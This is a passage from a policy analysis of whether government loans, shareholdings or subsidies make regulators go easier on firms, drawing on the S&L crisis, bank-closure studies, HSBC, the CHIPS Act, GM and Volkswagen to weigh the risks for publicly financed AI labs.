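Together these studies are good evidence that lenders can make borrowers safer, and that Pitchford's perverse effect was not the stronger one in practice. But the lenders were responding to costs they couldn't cancel. Dai, Landsman and Peng (2024), in *Spillover Effects of Environmental Enforcement Actions through Private Lending*, find that when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acts against one borrower, its lenders watch their other borrowers more closely, and those borrowers pollute less. A bank can't protect its loan by telling the EPA to drop the case. A government that has lent to a lab can protect its money either by making the lab more careful or by having its own regulator be more lenient, and leniency is often quicker.

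Governments may also have less reason than banks to charge for risk, because they are less likely to feel short of capital. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, find that banks largely ignore pollution risk when setting interest rates unless their own capital is tight. Even when banks did charge polluters more, emissions didn't fall. A government that priced its loan to reflect a lab's safety record might therefore change the lab's behavior very little unless it also demanded specific precautions.

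Guarantees can also weaken oversight by protecting the private lenders who might otherwise have monitored the lab. Jang (2025) finds in *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency* that banks tend to relax their monitoring of companies nearing bankruptcy when collateral fully covers their loans. A full government guarantee would reassure lenders at least as much. Unless the ministry monitors the lab itself, the lab may get less supervision from its creditors than it would have without the guarantee.

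### What became of the CHIPS Act conditions

Congress provided $39 billion for chip factories in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The programme shows how long conditions on public money can last, though it doesn't test how cautious lenders are, because most of the awards were grants. Fortune's *Chip makers will have to provide child care* (2023) reported that the Commerce Department announced in February 2023 that companies would have to provide affordable child care for their workers. The rule applied to companies taking at least $150 million in direct funding, according to KSL's *Feds hardwire child care benefits to $39B in CHIPS Act funding*, and covered construction workers as well as factory staff.

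The condition had some early success. By May 2024 five of the seven companies that had won grants were above the threshold, and one of them, the memory-chip maker Micron, had begun building a child-care centre (plans described in The 19th, 2024). The department also set financial conditions. It paid companies as they completed agreed stages of construction, and for 27 of the 40 projects it negotiated a share of unexpectedly high profits, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025).

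Then the administration changed. In March 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was looking for ways to target requirements that the administration considered "woke", according to Axios' *Commerce floats changes to CHIPS Act* (2025). By June he was telling senators that the department was renegotiating awards "for the benefit of the American taxpayer" (Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025)). In August the department rewrote its contract with the chipmaker Intel, with the results that Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists:

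| Condition on Intel's award | After August 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Reach project milestones before payment | Removed |
| Share cash from very profitable projects with the government | Removed |
| Follow workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| Don't spend the award on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Limit expansion of chipmaking in certain foreign countries | Kept |
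| Limit joint research with certain foreign entities | Kept |

The conditions that survived were mainly requirements of the CHIPS Act itself. Most of those that were only in the contract were dropped, which didn't require a vote in Congress. A safety condition in a lab's loan contract would be just as easy to remove if the company and a new minister both wanted it gone.

In return for the money, the government was to receive a 9.9% stake in Intel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), which would make it the company's largest shareholder. Intel may be an exception, since most other recipients have announced no changes to their awards. But in January 2026 the department also proposed a loan of up to $1.3 billion to the mining company USA Rare Earth, plus a grant, in exchange for shares. DLA Piper (2026) advises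 applicants for chip research funding to expect similar demands. A government that takes shares as well as making a loan gains from some risks that an ordinary lender would try to prevent.

### Before and after the money goes out

A company that is still waiting for money has a strong reason to keep its lender happy. Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion award before the new deal, and then got the remaining $5.7 billion at once. The Commerce Department may still be able to demand repayment if Intel breaks a surviving condition, but it can no longer withhold money from that award.

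A government keeps some leverage if it extends credit in stages. Suppose the ministry lets a lab draw on its $20 billion guarantee in four equal parts. After the first, the ministry has $5 billion at risk and can still refuse $15 billion. If a halt and an accident have the same effects on the lab's chance of default as before, the regulator's threshold is about 1.4%. The threshold rises with each further part, so the government becomes more reluctant to act as it loses bargaining power. After the last part, the threshold is 2.7% and the ministry has nothing left to refuse.

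Once the lab has received the full loan, the ministry's main threat is to declare a breach and demand early repayment. Doing so could bankrupt the lab and cause the loss the ministry fears, but the ministry may not have to demand repayment. Chatterjee and colleagues note that about 40% of companies with debt break a financial covenant at some point, usually without going bankrupt, because lenders can waive the breach or renegotiate. A ministry could likewise waive a breach if the lab improved its safety tests. However, the lab will only make real concessions if it believes the ministry might refuse to waive the breach.

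A lab close to failing has less reason to believe this. Suppose it can't make its payments, and the ministry would lose $12 billion by letting it fail today. If the ministry keeps the lab going for another year, the lab may recover and repay everything. If it doesn't recover, its chips will have lost value and the ministry will lose $16 billion. With a 40% chance of recovery, the expected loss from waiting is $9.6 billion, so waiting makes financial sense. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is $12.8 billion, and the ministry should let the lab fail. Officials may wait anyway, since the loss will then fall in a later budget and perhaps under a later government. While it waits, the ministry will have good reason to oppose a halt.

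A government might keep supporting a lab it has lent to even after an accident. *Environmental Risks*, a theoretical paper on whether banks should be liable for pollution, finds that liable banks are more willing to refinance a borrower after an accident. A government facing large claims from a lab's victims might prefer to keep the lab in business so that the lab could pay some of those claims. The yearly reestimates under American budget rules make the cost of such support harder to hide, but the agency that made the loan prepares them and can assume that the lab will recover.

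## What did bank regulators do when the state stood to lose?

Regulators often delayed closing failing banks. In the 1980s American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, partly because the government's insurance fund couldn't afford to close them, and the losses grew. Governments in emerging markets were similarly reluctant to close failing banks in the 1990s. By 2008 American regulators seem to have largely overcome this reluctance, and the agency that pays when a bank fails had some of the stricter supervisors.

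### How an empty fund kept insolvent lenders open

Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated them and also controlled the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), the fund that covered depositors' losses when an S&L failed. If the Board closed an insolvent S&L, the FSLIC had to pay.

Interest rates rose sharply around 1980. Savings and loans (S&Ls) had made decades-long loans at low fixed rates, but had to pay depositors the new, higher rates. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the agency that insures ordinary banks, counts 415 S&Ls that were insolvent by the end of 1982, with total assets of $220 billion. A national commission later estimated that closing them all in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured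 S&L deposits had $6.3 billion.

Closing an insolvent S&L forces the insurer to pay for losses that have already happened. The Board couldn't pay, so it changed the rules to let insolvent S&Ls stay open. It first lowered the requirement for capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before the insurer has to. The minimum fell from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982.

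The Board also let S&Ls count as capital assets that would be worth nothing if the S&L failed. Suppose a healthy S&L took over an insolvent one for nothing, and got a mortgage worth $80,000 along with a $100,000 debt to a depositor. It could record the $20,000 difference as an asset called goodwill and, from July 1982, write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital.

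These changes limited the Board's power to intervene, because it could take enforcement action only against an S&L that was short of capital under the Board's own rules. Excluding goodwill and similar items, 695 S&Ls were insolvent at the end of 1984, but only 71 were insolvent by the official measure. The fund couldn't have afforded to close even those 71.

The rest of the government wanted delay too. A cabinet group chaired by the treasury secretary firmly opposed spending cash on the problem. The Treasury and the White House budget office urged the Board to use promissory notes and forms of forbearance that wouldn't immediately add to the federal deficit. A finance ministry could press an AI regulator in the same way.

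### Gambling with insured deposits

The owners of an insolvent S&L that stays open have a strong reason to take risks. Suppose the S&L owes depositors $110 million and has assets worth $100 million. If the Board closes it, the owners get nothing and the fund pays $10 million. If it stays open and lends everything to property developers, its assets have a one-in-four chance of growing to $130 million and a three-in-four chance of shrinking to $80 million. The owners make $20 million if the gamble succeeds and lose nothing if it fails. The fund's expected loss more than doubles, to $22.5 million. Depositors have no reason to object, because the government insures them.

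Congress made such gambles easier in 1980 and 1982 by allowing S&Ls to lend developers the full appraised value of a project. S&Ls also put money into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, though the FDIC thinks property development caused most of the damage. Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, the industry's assets grew by 56%, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. Empire Savings, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984.

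A fast-growing S&L could look profitable for a long time. If a developer wanted $1 million for two years, the S&L might lend $1.28 million and use the extra $280,000 to pay itself the interest and fees. It could report a profit before the developer had sold any houses, and cover earlier losses by making more loans of the same kind.

The FDIC's figures show how far the fund fell behind:

| End of year | Insolvent S&Ls | Their assets | Insurance fund's reserves |
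| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 43 | $0.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1982 | 415 | $220 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1984 | 695 | $360 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1986 | 672 | $343 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| 1988 | 508 | $297 billion | −$75 billion |

In late 1984 the Board tried to limit growth and raise capital standards, but the industry, the administration and key members of Congress resisted. The industry also fought efforts to refill the fund in 1986 and 1987. The weakest S&Ls benefited from an empty fund because nobody could afford to close them. In 1988 the Board dealt with 222 S&Ls, but it had so little cash that it relied on notes, guarantees and tax breaks, which cost the government more. Congress abolished both the Board and its fund in 1989.

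### What the delay cost

The FDIC puts the cost of the savings and loan clean-up at about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Federal Reserve History's *Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the cost to taxpayers at up to $124 billion, and Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, mention published totals from under $100 billion to $500 billion.

Not all of the difference between the $25 billion estimate for 1983 and the $160 billion was due to delay. Some of the S&Ls that failed later had been solvent in 1983, and others didn't yet exist. Property prices in Texas and neighbouring states also collapsed, which would have ruined some lenders under any regulator. But the FDIC concludes that the government could have avoided much of the cost by accepting its obligation to depositors in the early 1980s.

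Leniency may also have hurt the wider economy. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states whose regulators were more lenient towards S&Ls with states whose regulators were less so. The lenient states had more lending and property activity at first, then larger falls in credit and output after the leniency ended in 1989. The paper estimates that stricter policy could have prevented the 1990–1991 recession.

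The empty fund may not have been the only reason regulators held back. Many officials believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. They were partly right, since a sharp fall in rates in 1983 returned many traditional S&Ls to profit. The Board was also short of good examiners, whom it paid an average of $24,775 a year in 1984, when the FDIC paid $32,505. It generally had only five enforcement lawyers.

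High interest rates had also hurt mutual savings banks, in much the same way. The FDIC, which insured them, had enough money to close the failing ones. It gave others some leeway on capital but kept them under tight control, and its losses were far smaller. That suggests that having enough money to close banks mattered, although the FDIC was also more independent of politicians than the Board was, and this favorable account is the FDIC's own.

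Ending the leniency was also expensive. In 1989 Congress ordered S&Ls to stop counting goodwill as capital within five years, which left some insolvent or close to it. Many sued, because the government had encouraged them to take over failing S&Ls on the understanding that the goodwill would count. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of three of them in 1996.

### Do regulators wait when many banks are weak?

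The S&L crisis is a single episode with several plausible causes. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) looked for a similar pattern among the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks in the sample, governments took over or closed 40, and other banks bought 32. Another bank may buy a weak bank before the regulator acts, so Brown and Dinç estimated the chances of both outcomes together.

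Governments were less likely to act against a failing bank if the country's other banks were weak. When the other banks' health improved from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the rate at which governments took over or closed failing banks rose by 15% to 40%. For example, if a failing bank had a 10% chance of being taken over or closed in a given year when other banks were weak, it would have an 11.5% to 14% chance when they were healthy. The estimate accounts for each bank's own size, capital and income.

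Brown and Dinç found that the effect was stronger in countries with larger budget deficits. This fits an argument they trace partly to the economist Edward Kane's 1989 work on the S&L crisis, that governments themselves have reasons to delay dealing with failing banks. A more innocent explanation is that regulators feared a chain of failures, but that should have made them more reluctant to close a bank that had borrowed heavily from other banks, and Brown and Dinç found no sign of this.

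The deficit result is the most direct statistical evidence that a government's finances can affect what its regulators do. It isn't proof, since countries with large deficits may also have weaker regulators. Brown and Dinç also lacked reliable data on milder measures, such as restricting a bank's activities, so a government that left a bank open may still have restrained it.

### What closing a bank costs the regulator

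Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, tried to measure regulators' reluctance to close troubled banks. They modeled an American regulator who must repeatedly decide whether to close a bank or wait. Waiting gives the bank a chance to recover but may increase the eventual cost to the insurance fund.

The method infers what regulators cared about from what they did. Suppose that leaving a certain kind of bank open for another year typically adds $5 million to the fund's losses, and regulators usually leave such banks open. They must either see some other drawback to closure that they value at $5 million or more, or care much less about next year's losses than about this year's. By comparing many banks in different conditions, researchers can estimate how large these unobserved drawbacks are and what they depend on.

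Kang and colleagues attribute delayed closures to regulators' wish to defer costs, their reluctance to close the largest and smallest troubled banks, and political influence. The hidden costs of closing a bank could be social, such as the harm to a town that loses its only bank, or personal, such as damage to an official's career. The estimate can't easily separate the two, and its accuracy depends on how well the model represents what regulators knew.

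The findings apply to 1986–1992. According to *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015), a summary from the University of Texas at Dallas, the researchers found that these problems had disappeared by 2008–2012. Wardlaw credits regulators, who had examined their mistakes after the earlier failures. A 1991 law had also required them to act sooner as a bank's capital fell. Whatever the cause, the change suggests that a government with money at stake can learn to act promptly, even during a severe financial crisis.

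### When two supervisors take turns at the same bank

Strictness is hard to compare across regulators because they supervise different banks, and banks can often choose their regulator. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using an American rule under which state and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Since the schedule is fixed in advance, any consistent difference in their ratings should come from the examiners, not the banks.

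Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made 38%. State examiners made more of the upgrades, reversing some of the federal decisions. A switch from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings over time. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital while a federal agency examined them.

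State regulators seem to have been lenient mainly because they were concerned about the local economy, above all unemployment. State agencies also had fewer staff and less money. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

State regulators were more lenient than the FDIC, even though their governments had less to lose. When a state bank fails, the FDIC's insurance fund loses money, but the state's treasury doesn't. These results therefore don't fit a simple theory that regulators are lenient when their own government stands to lose. An official who worries about lost jobs may be reluctant to act even if the government has lent nothing.

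The FDIC was strict where the insurer in the S&L crisis had been lenient, but the two were dealing with lenders in different condition. Examiners took turns only at banks with one of the two best ratings, where a downgrade can prevent a failure and save the insurer money. The S&L regulator was dealing with lenders that had already failed. A lender to an AI lab might likewise welcome early safety tests at a healthy lab and oppose a halt at one that was nearly out of cash. Protecting the insurance fund can't fully explain the FDIC's strictness, though, because the Federal Reserve doesn't run the fund and still made 73% of the downgrades at the banks it shared with the states, compared with 60% for the FDIC at its banks.

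State supervisors objected strongly to an early draft of the study. Their association, CSBS (2012), argued in an open letter that state and federal agencies coordinate their examinations, that harsher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, and that the draft had no evidence for its suggestion that banks had captured state regulators. Coordination would tend to hide differences between examiners, so it doesn't explain why the study found such large ones. The accuracy objection is stronger. The 2013 version answers it partly by showing that states with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and costlier ones.

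*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It uses the same rotation to compare banks that happened to get a stricter examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis with similar banks that didn't. Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4%, so some banks stayed open only because their examiner was lenient. Regulators closed the strictly supervised banks about a year sooner, and the insurer's losses on those that failed were around 9% lower relative to their assets.

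Strictly supervised banks also lent less, even for types of loan that had fairly low default rates during the crisis. Correia and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between strictness and forbearance, and think some temporary leniency can be justified in a crisis. A regulator that delays may be protecting borrowers as well as the government's accounts, so it is difficult to infer its motive from the delay alone.

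CSBS also complained that researchers were looking for leniency in the wrong place, since the largest banks had received the most generous treatment. In November 2008, when the FDIC's board was considering a rescue of Citigroup, the bank's federal supervisor was about to have to close Citigroup's national banks for lack of funds, yet still rated the bank's access to cash at 3. When asked why, the head of the supervising agency said that the rating essentially anticipated the bank's position after the board approved the rescue. The FDIC's chair replied that other banks weren't rated on that basis.

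### HSBC and "too big to jail"

In December 2012 the US Justice Department decided not to prosecute HSBC, a British bank that had let drug traffickers and targets of American sanctions move money. Instead the bank paid $1.92 billion in penalties and accepted a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to MPA, a mortgage trade magazine. Prosecutors drop the charges at the end of such an agreement if the company has kept its promises.

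In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might harm the national or even the world economy. Critics took this as an admission that big banks were above the law. Two months later he told a House committee that people had misunderstood him, and that the Justice Department would charge any bank if it could prove its case.

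*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, gives an account of how the HSBC decision was made. The committee never officially adopted the report, and the staff worked for opponents of the Democratic administration, but they drew on internal government documents. Getting those documents took about three years and subpoenas to both the Justice Department and the Treasury, according to the committee's summary, which Truthout reproduces.

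Specialist prosecutors in the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting HSBC. OCCRP's *United States* (2016), an article by a network of investigative journalists, reports that the British finance minister, George Osborne, and HSBC's British regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then warned that criminal proceedings could cause "financial calamity". British officials wrote to the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and a Treasury official said that the FSA's phone calls had set off a "firestorm". The US attorney general, Eric Holder, overruled the prosecutors.

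The staff report, as quoted by OCCRP, concludes that the FSA "appears to have played a significant role" in the decision. Mary Kreiner Ramirez, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, told Gulf News (*Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*) that Holder seemed to have given more weight to the FSA's concerns than to those of American agencies.

Defenders of the department's record point out that large banks paid record penalties, and that prosecutors need evidence that will convince a jury. This is a good explanation of why so few bankers went to prison, because it is hard to prove what an individual executive knew. It is a weaker explanation of why the department settled with HSBC instead of prosecuting it, because the department's own specialists thought they had a case and the bank accepted responsibility for its conduct in the settlement.

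Later cases cast doubt on the warnings of disaster. In 2014 two other very large foreign banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to American criminal charges, and BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion. Neither collapsed as a result, though it helped that regulators let them keep their American licences. Prosecutors may have been too quick to believe that a conviction would destroy HSBC, although nobody could have been sure in 2012 that the bank would survive one.

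Fear of a financial crisis, which the government might have had to pay for, influenced the decision on HSBC, even though the United States hadn't lent to the bank and didn't own any of it. The most forceful objections came from another country, whose regulator acted as the bank's advocate. Japan could do much the same if an American regulator wanted to halt an OpenAI model, since Japanese public lenders are financing the power plant for the company's Ohio data centre.

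HSBC's penalty was huge, but it brought in money and left the bank's business intact, whereas a conviction might have led to the bank losing its licence. For similar reasons, a government with shares in a lab might prefer to fine the lab rather than halt its work.

### How far AI labs resemble banks

Closing a bank is final, as Wardlaw points out in the University of Texas summary. A safety halt may last a few weeks and affect one model, while the lab keeps selling its others. Regulators would therefore probably be less reluctant to order a short halt than studies of bank closures suggest. An examiner's downgrade is more comparable to a short halt, and the rotation studies show that examiners differ considerably even over downgrades.

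A failing bank, however, is easier to deal with than a failing AI lab would be. Correia and colleagues describe how American regulators nearly always close banks on a Friday and usually sell them to another bank that takes over all the deposits. No agency has a comparable routine for a failing lab, or a fund to pay for it. So officials who think a halt might bankrupt a lab have more reason to fear the consequences than a bank regulator who has a buyer ready.

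Deposit insurance also let S&Ls increase the government's exposure on their own. An insolvent S&L could attract more insured deposits by offering a higher interest rate, then gamble with those too. A lab with a $20 billion guarantee, by contrast, would need the government's agreement to raise it to $40 billion.

When the savings and loan regulator delayed, its own insurance fund faced a larger bill later, so a far-sighted insurer had good reason to be strict. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on the public, not on a regulator's fund, so the reforms that made American bank regulators act sooner may not work as well for AI. The HSBC case is a better guide, because the victims of drug gangs weren't the bank's creditors either.

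Examiners' ratings predict most bank failures within a year quite accurately, so a regulator that leaves a failing bank open usually knows the bank is failing. Tests of AI models are less precise, so an AI regulator could dismiss a worrying result as a fluke even more easily than officials in the 1980s dismissed the S&Ls' losses as paper losses.

A regulator could also loosen the test itself. The Bank Board rarely had to excuse an S&L for breaking the capital rules, because it had rewritten the rules so that most insolvent S&Ls complied. An AI regulator could raise the score at which a model counts as dangerous, so that no lab would be in breach and no official would have to waive a penalty. If the government had promised the looser standard as part of a financing deal, the lab might sue when a later government tried to tighten it, as the S&Ls did over goodwill.

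Brown and Dinç found that governments hesitated most to act when many banks were weak at once. A slump could similarly weaken several AI labs in the same year. A regulator willing to halt one lab's model when the industry was thriving might then hesitate to halt any lab's model.

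## Do regulators go easier on firms the state owns, subsidises or buys from?

Regulators often go easier on these firms, but it is seldom clear that the government's financial stake is the reason. American regulators fine government-owned power plants and hospitals less often than private ones, and American states seem to enforce the law less strictly against companies they subsidise. The US Defense Department keeps buying from suppliers involved in fraud cases, although other agencies still penalise them. Official inquiries into the two best-known cases of suspected favouritism towards a partly government-owned company, General Motors and Volkswagen, found weak regulation but did not show that the government's shareholding caused it.

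Governments don't choose companies at random, which weakens all of this evidence. They run utilities in places that private investors avoid, rescue carmakers that are about to fail and subsidise firms with political friends. Regulators might have treated these companies differently anyway.

### Fines for public power plants

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American laws. The clean-air data covered 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. The drinking-water data covered 4,277 utilities, 89% of them public, from 2010 to 2013. The study adjusted for past violations, facility size, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county, among other things.

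| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of clean-air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of clean-air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air breach | 1% less likely | No |
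| A fine for a clean-air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Only the last three rows measure how regulators respond to a violation, and of those, only the difference in fines is unlikely to be due to chance. That difference is about five percentage points, which implies that regulators fined private offenders in roughly one case in four and publicly owned offenders in one in five.

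Konisky and Teodoro suggest several reasons why regulators might go easier on public bodies. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and a regulator can't realistically shut down a city's only water supplier. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

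Protecting their own treasuries was probably not one of regulators' main reasons for going easier on public power plants. Local governments owned 87% of these plants, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules, so a state that spared a town's plant was usually not saving itself money. The study is better evidence that officials dislike punishing other officials than that they protect their own government's investments.

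Public utilities may serve poorer places and may have to win political support before they can raise prices to pay for repairs, which could explain some of their higher violation rates. A tight budget could also explain why they more often failed to take samples or report results, though bad source water can't. Konisky and Teodoro no longer found a clear difference in violations when they included every kind of large air polluter instead of only power plants and hospitals.

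An AI lab 5% owned by the government would be very different from a municipal waterworks. It could pay a fine without asking taxpayers for the money, and its other shareholders would bear 95% of the cost.

### General Motors under the Treasury

The federal government owned shares in General Motors (GM), a profit-seeking company, while also regulating the safety of its cars. The Treasury held about 61% of GM from July 2009, cut its stake below half in November 2010 and sold its last shares in December 2013. *Analyst Predicts U.S. Policy Makers Will Favor GM, Chrysler* (Diem, 2009) reported a forecast by the economist Sean McAlinden that the government's stakes in the two companies would lead to policies favouring them.

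Critics soon pointed to the treatment of GM's rival Toyota, which recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 after reports of sudden acceleration. In February 2010 the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, advised owners to stop driving the recalled cars, but withdrew the remark the same day. Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think* calls the remark reckless and blames it for a plunge in Toyota's share price. Two months later the car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), fined Toyota $16.4 million, the most the law allowed, for reporting a defect late.

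NHTSA had good reason to be strict by then. A crash near San Diego in August 2009 had killed four people and made the problem national news. In 2014 Toyota admitted misleading its customers and paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reports that auditors found in 2011 that NHTSA had followed its established procedures when it investigated Toyota. But an agency can follow its procedures and still choose to pursue one company harder than another, so the finding doesn't settle the question of motive.

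Before 2009 the regulator had been lenient with Toyota. It investigated the company's runaway cars eight times but ordered only two small recalls, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective*. The regulator became stricter soon after the Treasury bought into GM, as the critics' theory would predict, but also soon after the San Diego crash.

GM had a worse defect. The ignition switch in several of its models could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*. GM began its recall in February 2014, and The Federalist's *GM Sure Recalled a Lot of Cars* (2014) pointed out that this was two months after the government sold its last shares. In 2010, when a congressman asked about Chevrolet Cobalts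 that lost speed without warning, NHTSA replied that it had "insufficient evidence" to open an investigation, according to The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014).

However, NHTSA made its most important mistake before the bailout. The inspector general's auditors found that in June 2007 GM gave the agency a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason why airbags had failed in a fatal crash. Two employees reviewed the report and missed the link. That November, 13 months before the government lent GM any money, the agency considered investigating the airbag failures and decided against it. The employee monitoring the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over the job.

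The auditors blamed poor data, weak analysis and a failure to train and supervise staff properly. NHTSA received about 330 complaints a day and set aside about 90% of them after a quick look. Republicans on a House committee had good reason to publicise any favouritism by the Obama administration, but they too criticised the agency's competence. PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014) reports their conclusion that the agency misunderstood how cars worked and failed to share information.

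In early 2010, while the Treasury still owned most of GM, NHTSA investigated the Cobalt's power steering, and GM recalled about 1.3 million cars. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting the company. Another explanation for the timing of the 2014 recall is that in 2013 an engineer working for a dead driver's family discovered that GM had changed the switch years earlier without changing its part number, which had helped to hide the defect.

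Government ownership of GM therefore can't explain NHTSA's decision in 2007, and there is little evidence that it made the agency more lenient afterwards. Nobody can rule this out, because the agency didn't always record why it chose not to investigate. A better test would compare how many complaints it took for NHTSA to open a case against GM and against Ford, which took no bailout, before and after July 2009.

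### Volkswagen and Lower Saxony

In the Volkswagen case, one government owned shares and another approved the cars. The German state of Lower Saxony has about 20% of the company's votes, two seats on its supervisory board and the power to block major decisions. Volkswagen employs more than 100,000 people there. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revealed that the company had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

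A German federal agency had approved these cars. If the agency was too trusting, it wasn't protecting federal shares, because the federal government had sold the last of its Volkswagen stake in 1988, though federal politicians cared a great deal about the car industry's jobs and exports. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that EU governments had failed to look for such software, even though they had known for years that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in tests. Many of those governments owned no part of any carmaker. In a separate inquiry by the German parliament, the governing parties found no fault with the federal government, and the opposition disagreed.

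France is a closer comparison, because the French state regulated Renault and owned between 15% and 20% of it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2016 that a French government inquiry had left important details about Renault's emissions out of its published findings. But France's consumer-fraud office sent its findings on Renault to prosecutors, who opened a formal investigation in January 2017. Different officials of the same government seem to have behaved differently, as with the bank examiners who took turns.

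Lower Saxony showed signs of being too close to Volkswagen. The state's premier, Stephan Weil, sat on the company's board, and in October 2015 his office sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal. He said this was only to check facts and avoid legal problems.

Lower Saxony's prosecutors nevertheless fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, and the money went to the state budget. The state owned about 12% of the company's capital, so if the fine reduced Volkswagen's value by €1 billion, the state lost about €120 million on its shares and gained €1 billion in cash. Like the part-owner of a fined lab in the earlier example, it had little financial reason to avoid the fine.

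### Subsidised companies that break the law

Subsidies may also weaken enforcement, even though most leave a government with nothing to recover. Raghunandan (2024), in *Government Subsidies and Corporate Misconduct*, studied American companies that were individually granted subsidies, such as a tax break for opening a factory. Companies were more likely to break the law in a state after it subsidised them, but not in the other states where they operated. Raghunandan attributes the increase to lenient enforcement by the subsidising state.

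Leniency is hard to measure because a fall in penalties could also mean companies are behaving better. Raghunandan gets around this by using dual sovereignty, the American principle that the federal government and a state can each enforce their own laws against the same conduct. Federal officials have no particular reason to protect a company that a governor has subsidised, so their penalties give an independent measure of how often the company breaks the law.

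Suppose that federal and state agencies each penalise a company ten times in a state during the three years before that state subsidises it. In the three years after the subsidy, federal penalties there rise to fifteen, while state penalties stay at ten and federal penalties in other states do not rise. This pattern suggests that the company broke the law more often in the subsidising state and that the state overlooked the increase. If the company had only built a bigger factory, with more workers and more accidents, state penalties should have risen too. If it had become more careless everywhere, federal penalties should also have risen in other states.

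*Study Shows the Nexus Between Corporate Subsidies and Corporate Malfeasance*, an account in Boondoggle, a newsletter critical of subsidies, reports that misconduct rose only while the administration that had granted the subsidy was in power. It didn't rise if the governor and the state's attorney general came from different parties. This is difficult to explain without leniency, because a bigger factory would have more accidents whichever party the attorney general belonged to.

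It is less certain that the subsidy itself caused the leniency, because political connections can bring a company both. ProMarket describes how New Jersey awarded more than $1 billion to 22 companies while a friend of Governor Chris Christie oversaw the awards, and 21 of the companies had close ties to Christie and his party. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* gives evidence that politically connected companies also get milder treatment from the federal EPA. The party test can't separate the two causes, because an attorney general from the opposing party would have no wish to protect the governor's friends, whether or not they were subsidised. Misconduct rose after the subsidy, which is some evidence that the subsidy was the cause, but a company might have gained its political influence at about the same time.

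Politicians may be lenient because they want a subsidised project to look like a success. Slattery finds that American governors gain two to three percentage points of the vote in counties that win a subsidised project. The gain doesn't depend on the number of jobs the company promises, and it appears only if the news media cover the deal. A governor who has publicly opened a data centre would be embarrassed if the state's regulator then accused the data centre's owner of breaking the law, even if the state no longer had money at risk.

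The form of support may also matter. In an earlier paper, *Government subsidies and corporate fraud*, Raghunandan found more financial fraud among companies that had received tax breaks from their home state, but not among those that had received cash grants. One possible reason is that cash grants attract more outside scrutiny. A large public loan to an AI lab would also attract scrutiny, so it might produce less leniency than a little-known tax break. But different regulators handle financial fraud and unsafe products, and with a loan, unlike a grant or a tax break, the government still has money it can lose.

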